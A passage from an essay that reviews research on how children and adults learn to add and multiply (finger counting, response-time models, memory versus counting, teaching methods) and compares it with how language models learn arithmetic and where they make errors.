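| Counting both numbers in one run | 12% (42%) | 13% (50%) | 7% (47%) | 1% (79%) |
| Counting on from one number | 1% (100%) | 2% (79%) | 5% (88%) | 12% (92%) |
| No fingers | 51% (38%) | 49% (72%) | 62% (85%) | 80% (96%) |

The rest are finger movements that fitted none of these methods. Answers without fingers include guesses and silent counting as well as remembered answers. The children improved more than the table suggests, because those who got at least eight of the ten easy sums right went on to harder ones.

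The psychologist Robert Siegler compared children's methods to overlapping waves, because a new method becomes more common while older ones are still in use. The Swiss children fit this description. Of the 142 who took part throughout and used their fingers, 57 used all three finger methods at some point and 54 used two. Some also skipped stages. Of the 70 who stopped using their fingers during the study, 28 were still counting everything in the last session before they stopped.

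### Timing the counts

Response times can reveal counting that nobody sees. Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, set out several precise models of how a first-grader might add. Groen and Parkman then timed first-graders on sums up to 5 + 4 in a 1972 study. The best predictor of a child's time was the smaller of the two numbers:

time = a + b × (smaller number).

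Here a is the time for everything except counting, such as reading the sum and pressing a button, and b is the time for one count. The formula describes a child who counts up from the larger number. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) reports that b was about 410 milliseconds, so 3 + 5 would take about 1.2 seconds of counting and 1 + 5 about 0.4. Sums of equal numbers, such as 3 + 3, were faster and didn't follow the formula, which suggests that the children already knew those answers.

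For adults, b was only 20 milliseconds, which would mean counting 50 numbers a second. Groen and Parkman thought this was too fast for counting. They proposed that adults nearly always remember the answer and count only when memory fails, about 5% of the time. If counting takes 410 milliseconds per number in those cases and the other 95% need no counting, the average is about 20 milliseconds per number, as observed.

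### From counting to remembering

People take longer and make more errors on arithmetic problems with larger numbers, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. In 1984, Siegler and Shrager proposed a theory to explain both this effect and the shift from counting to memory. In their theory, a child's memory links each sum to several possible answers, some more strongly than others. If no link is strong enough, the child counts, which strengthens the link to whatever answer the count gives. A child who miscounts 3 + 4 strengthens the link to 6 or 8. Larger sums take more counting, so children make more mistakes on them. More wrong answers then compete with the right one, which makes recall slower.

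*A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) implements this theory as a small neural network that adds numbers from 1 to 5. When its confidence in a recalled answer is low, it counts on simulated fingers and then trains on the result. Early in training, its answers to 3 + 4 included 3 and 4 (repeating a number from the question), 5 (the next number after 3 and 4) and miscounts around 7. Its use of finger counting rose, then fell to zero as recall improved. When addition started before the network could count well, the two skills interfered with each other for a while. The network shows that the theory can produce this pattern, but it can't confirm that children work this way, because Rahman and Shrager designed it to follow the theory.

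Other explanations for the problem-size effect are that larger sums appear less often in school textbooks and that adults don't always rely on memory for them. Barrouillet and Thevenot cite a 1996 study by LeFevre and colleagues in which adults said they recalled more than 80% of small sums but only 47% of sums above 10, excluding sums of two equal numbers. In *Give or Take* (2025), people said they remembered the answer to 63% of additions, counted for 24% and changed the sum into an easier one for 10%.

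The mistakes people make in multiplication also look like mistakes of memory. Campbell and Graham (1985), in *Mental Multiplication Skill*, found that most wrong answers were correct answers to a related problem. For 7 × 8, people say 48 (6 × 8) or 63 (7 × 9) much more often than 55 or 57.

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that practice doesn't speed up the counting itself. Each time someone solves a sum, memory stores that occasion separately. When the sum comes up again, the stored answers race against counting, and the first to finish determines the response. With more stored answers, the fastest is likely to be faster, so the time after N attempts should follow a power law,

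time = a + b × N⁻ᶜ,

which falls steeply at first and then levels off. The spread of the times should shrink at the same rate.

Logan tested this on adults with a kind of arithmetic they had never practised, in which A + 2 = C because C is two letters after A. They judged whether such equations were true. At first they said they counted through the alphabet, which took 400 to 500 milliseconds per letter. Over 12 sessions, they saw each of 80 problems 72 times. For true equations that added 2, the curve fitted to their response times fell from about 2.4 seconds to about 0.9 seconds over the 72 attempts.

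The curve fitted less well for equations that added 5. Times dropped more quickly after about 24 attempts, when several people started deliberately memorising these problems because they were the hardest. In similar experiments in 1997, Rickard found that people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th attempt at each problem. The power law described the times for each method separately but not all the times together, which counts against Logan's theory. Logan and Rickard agree that what people learn by practice is specific to the problems they practised, which matters for the comparison with models.

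### Do adults remember 3 + 4, or count very fast?

Barrouillet and Thevenot questioned whether adults answer the smallest sums from memory. They timed 91 students on the 16 sums of numbers from 1 to 4, with six attempts at each. Except for sums of equal numbers, the time rose by about 20 milliseconds for each unit added to either number. For example, 4 + 1 took longer than 3 + 1 (709 against 687 milliseconds), although there is no obvious reason people would have learned it less well. Only 15 of the 91 students showed no such increase.

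Barrouillet and Thevenot suggest that most adults still work out small sums by counting, moving rapidly along a mental number line or list. Answer times rose with the size of the numbers, by 26 milliseconds per unit for students with low scores on tests of working memory (the short-term store for information in use) and by 8 for high scorers. They also cite an experiment in which people added faster when the plus sign appeared 150 milliseconds before the numbers. People can't look up a remembered fact before they see the numbers, but they could prepare a general procedure. Showing the sign early didn't help with multiplication, which people learn as tables.

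Critics point to sums that should take the same time if adults count. In one set of data, adults who said they almost always remembered the answer took 795 milliseconds for 1 + 4 and 843 for 2 + 3, although both add up to 5. If adults do count, the steady rise in response time with both numbers implies that they have automated counting from 1. That would be odd, because children give up that method in favour of counting on.

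The effects of practice also help show whether people count to an answer or remember it. Someone who solves B + 3 by counting from B to E passes through the answers to B + 1 and B + 2, and practising B + 3 makes people faster at both. Campbell and Chen ran the same test with ordinary numbers in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*, which reports three experiments with 108 people. Practising 4 + 3 did not make people faster at 4 + 2 or 4 + 1, which is what one would expect if people remember each sum separately.

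Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, reply that the critics' memory model predicts a problem-size effect for all small sums. In their group's data, answer times rose with problem size only when both numbers were 4 or less. Times didn't rise for the other problems with sums from 7 to 10, leaving out those with a 1. They explain the boundary by the limits of attention, which can hold about four items at once. Critics say that problems adding up to 9 or 10 are unusually easy to remember and hide the trend, but Thevenot and Barrouillet found no rise even without the problems that add up to 10.

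A 2023 brain-imaging study, *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, reports that part of the parietal cortex, a region involved in handling numbers, responds more to the size of very small sums as people grow up. This fits the idea that counting gets faster rather than disappearing. Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, argues that the evidence for memory isn't clear-cut, and *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains* describes the question as unsettled. The lack of transfer is the strongest evidence for memory, and the boundary at 4 is the hardest result for memory models to explain. The answer may also differ between people, since only some students in the 2013 experiment showed the pattern.

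### Multiplying 47 by 36 in the head

Counting needs working memory even for a small sum. *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* gives the example of 9 + 4, where a person has to remember the 9, raise the total at each count (10, 11, 12, 13) and keep track of how many counts they have done. Recalling that 9 + 4 is 13 takes a single step, without tracking a count or a running total. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* points out that splitting a sum into easier ones also leaves an intermediate result to remember. For 5 + 7, a person who first works out 5 + 5 has to remember the 10 until they add the 2.

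Long multiplication needs much more bookkeeping. To work out 47 × 36 mentally, a person might first get 1,410 from 47 × 30. Then 40 × 6 is 240 and 7 × 6 is 42. While working out the 42, the person has to remember the 1,410, the 240 and what is left of the question. None of these steps is hard, but the intermediate results are easy to forget. Writing them on paper solves the problem for a person, much as writing them in the text does for a model.

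Some people learn to calculate quickly without paper by picturing an abacus and moving its beads in their imagination. In *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus*, Frank and Barner (2012) studied children in India who had this training and concluded that they stored the picture as separate columns, each a single unit in visual memory. Hearing or saying words while calculating disturbed these children little, but it did disturb people without the training. In a three-year randomised trial with Indian schoolchildren, Barner and colleagues (2016) found that mental abacus training improved arithmetic but not general working memory. So the training seems to give children a better way to use the memory they have, but they still work through a problem one bead movement at a time.

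### Learning a method or learning the answers

The closest human parallel to answer-only training comes from French kindergartens. In the third experiment of *Finger counting training enhances addition performance in kindergarteners* (Poletti, Krenger and colleagues, 2024), 84 five- and six-year-olds had six ten-minute lessons over two weeks. One group learned to solve 15 sums by counting on their fingers. The other group repeated the same sums and answers aloud until they could say the answers from memory. The table gives the share of test sums each group got right before and after the lessons.

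| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finger counting, all 30 children | 51.6% | 91.8% |
| Answers by heart, all 54 children | 47.0% | 62.9% |
| Finger counting, the 9 who didn't use their fingers before | 22.2% | 90.7% |
| Answers by heart, the 22 who didn't use their fingers before | 15.9% | 39.4% |

Researchers often measure such gaps as an effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The effect size was 1.36, which is very large, for children who hadn't used their fingers before, and 0.13 for children who already used them.

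The test sums had the smaller number first, while those in the lessons had the larger first. A child who had learned 5 + 3 = 8 by heart therefore needed to see that 3 + 5 is the same sum, but a child who could count on fingers did not. The group of nine is small, and 18 of the 48 children who had started in the finger-counting group missed a test, so the numbers are uncertain. But the first experiment in the same paper, with 328 children, also found a large gain from finger counting compared with no extra lessons, and the gain was still there six weeks later.

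Older students also benefit from seeing the steps. Sweller and Cooper (1985), in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, had some students study solved equations while others solved the same equations themselves. Studying the solutions took less time, and those students later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but they had no advantage on problems with a different structure. Similarly, models trained on written steps often fail on problems larger than those they were trained on.

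Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) generalized from such results in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*. They argue that a beginner who searches for a solution uses up the working memory needed to learn from it, so teachers should explain the method, at least until students know enough to guide themselves.

The evidence is more mixed than that title suggests. *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) combined 164 studies. Across 580 comparisons, students who were taught directly did better than students left to discover things without help (effect size 0.38). The average taught student scored higher than about 65% of the others. Across another 360 comparisons, discovery with help, such as feedback or worked examples, did better than other kinds of teaching (effect size 0.30).

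Manu Kapur's research on "productive failure" is the main reply to Kirschner and colleagues. In *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014), Kapur had some students try problems on a new topic before the lesson and others after it. Both groups learned the procedure well, but those who tried the problems first understood the concept better and did better on unfamiliar problems. Sinha and Kapur's *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021) combined 53 such studies and found that trying problems first gave an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations.

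These findings conflict less than the debate suggests, because productive failure ends with a teacher explaining the method. The studies differ on when to show students the steps, but none supports the idea that students do best if nobody ever shows them.

### People and models on the same sums

A few recent studies give people and models the same problems. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues that compared how long people took to answer with how much reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The model tended to write more on problems that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57 across problems of the same kind and was 0.97 across the averages for seven kinds of task.

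Hu and Wang tested two open-weight OpenAI models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights, on a set of problems that included 168 arithmetic problems 60 people had also solved. Half of the arithmetic problems were in digits and half in words. They compared easier problems with harder ones in four ways: addition with subtraction, no carry with a carry, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. The models wrote more on the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons, and people were slower on it in all eight of theirs. Carries clearly slowed people down when the problems were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same difference.

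Critics of this research point out that models also write long answers to trivial questions such as 2 + 2, and that two systems can have difficulty with the same problems while working in different ways. The comparison also concerns written reasoning, so it has little bearing on direct answers. A model that answers in a single pass takes the same time over an easy sum as over a hard one, so the problem-size effect can appear only as a higher error rate on larger problems. An experiment on direct answers would therefore have to compare models' errors with people's times or errors.

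### Where the comparison holds, and where it only seems to

Like children, models can learn the steps first and become fast later. In *A Small Math Model*, the network trains on answers that it worked out by counting. GPT-2 Small learned to answer nine-digit multiplication problems directly after Deng and colleagues gradually removed the written steps from its training.

But people and GPT-2 Small may learn different things from practice. If Logan is right, practice replaces a person's steps with stored answers, which help only with the problems the person has practised. GPT-2 Small can't have stored its answers, because there are about 800 million billion pairs of nine-digit numbers and it trained on fewer than a million. It does the whole calculation in its layers, while the children with a mental abacus still move one bead after another. If Barrouillet and Thevenot are right that adults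 add small numbers by counting very fast, GPT-2 Small's success would be more like those adults' success, but Barrouillet and Thevenot apply their theory only to sums of numbers up to 4.

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) compares models' quick answers on easy sums with mental arithmetic, where repeated exposure lets the answer come to mind without conscious steps. The comparison fits the outcome but is a poor guide to the mechanism, because Claude 3.5 Haiku still calculates 36 + 59, a sum it must have seen many times.

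Children and networks both learn poorly from bare answers, though probably for different reasons. The French children who learned answers by heart had only 15 sums, and their task was to remember the answers, not to look for a rule. The networks that failed at long multiplication had far more examples, but training probably rewarded a half-learned method too little, as with parity. Intermediate steps help both people and networks, but that does little to explain why each fails without them.

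Models' wrong answers also partly resemble people's. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open-weight models 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four digits. The prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign. When Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion weights, got a product wrong, its answer was only 1.1% off on average, or about 19 for a product like 1,692. People's errors on multiplication tables are also fairly close to the right answer, but they are usually correct answers to a neighbouring problem.

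When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the right parity (odd or even) in 92.7% of cases. Chance would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. In the two highest places, most wrong digits were off by one (64% and 85%). Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model keeps track of a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, as one might expect from a model that stores numbers as waves with several periods. But the other two families of models, Llama and Gemma, showed no such pattern. They were also much less accurate, so their errors may have been closer to guesses.

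Bie and colleagues found that three leading models from 2025 made most of their errors on long additions either by shifting one of the numbers or by getting a carry wrong in a column whose digits add up to 9 or 10. Together, these two causes covered 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Shifting a number is also a familiar mistake in written schoolwork. The carry errors are less human, because a model that estimates whether a carry is coming is more likely to confuse 9 with 10 than a person who adds column by column.

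### Time, memory and explanations

People can hold only a few intermediate results in mind, but they can take as long as they want, so someone can finish a 40-step mental calculation as long as they don't forget those few numbers. A model that answers directly has much more room for intermediate results but can take only a limited number of steps. This may be why some models can do four-digit multiplications that almost no one can do without paper, yet fail on chains of small operations that a patient adult can work through mentally.

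People can also learn from an explanation. Poletti and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which Baroody showed 14 children how to add by counting everything. Nine learned it after one to three demonstrations, and the other five needed 12 to 21. A network trained only on sums can't receive an explanation. A general-purpose model can follow one in its prompt when it writes out the steps, but the explanation doesn't enable it to carry out the method within its layers.

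People's and models' accounts of how they reached an answer are unreliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, but it had not done so. If adults work out small sums by counting very fast, those who say they remembered the answer are also wrong.

The gap in the number of examples is large but hard to measure fairly. Lee and colleagues' small network needed at least 1,000 sums to learn three-digit addition, while the French children needed six short lessons. But the children were learning much smaller sums and could already speak, count and recognise numbers, whereas the network started with random weights. A fairer comparison would be with a pretrained model, though even the largest GPT-3 model got most three-digit sums wrong after 1,000 ordinary examples.

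Learning a method from someone who knows it may take a few demonstrations, but both people and models need a great deal of practice to answer without the method. The adults in Logan's experiment saw 5,760 letter problems in total before they could quickly answer the 80 different problems among them.
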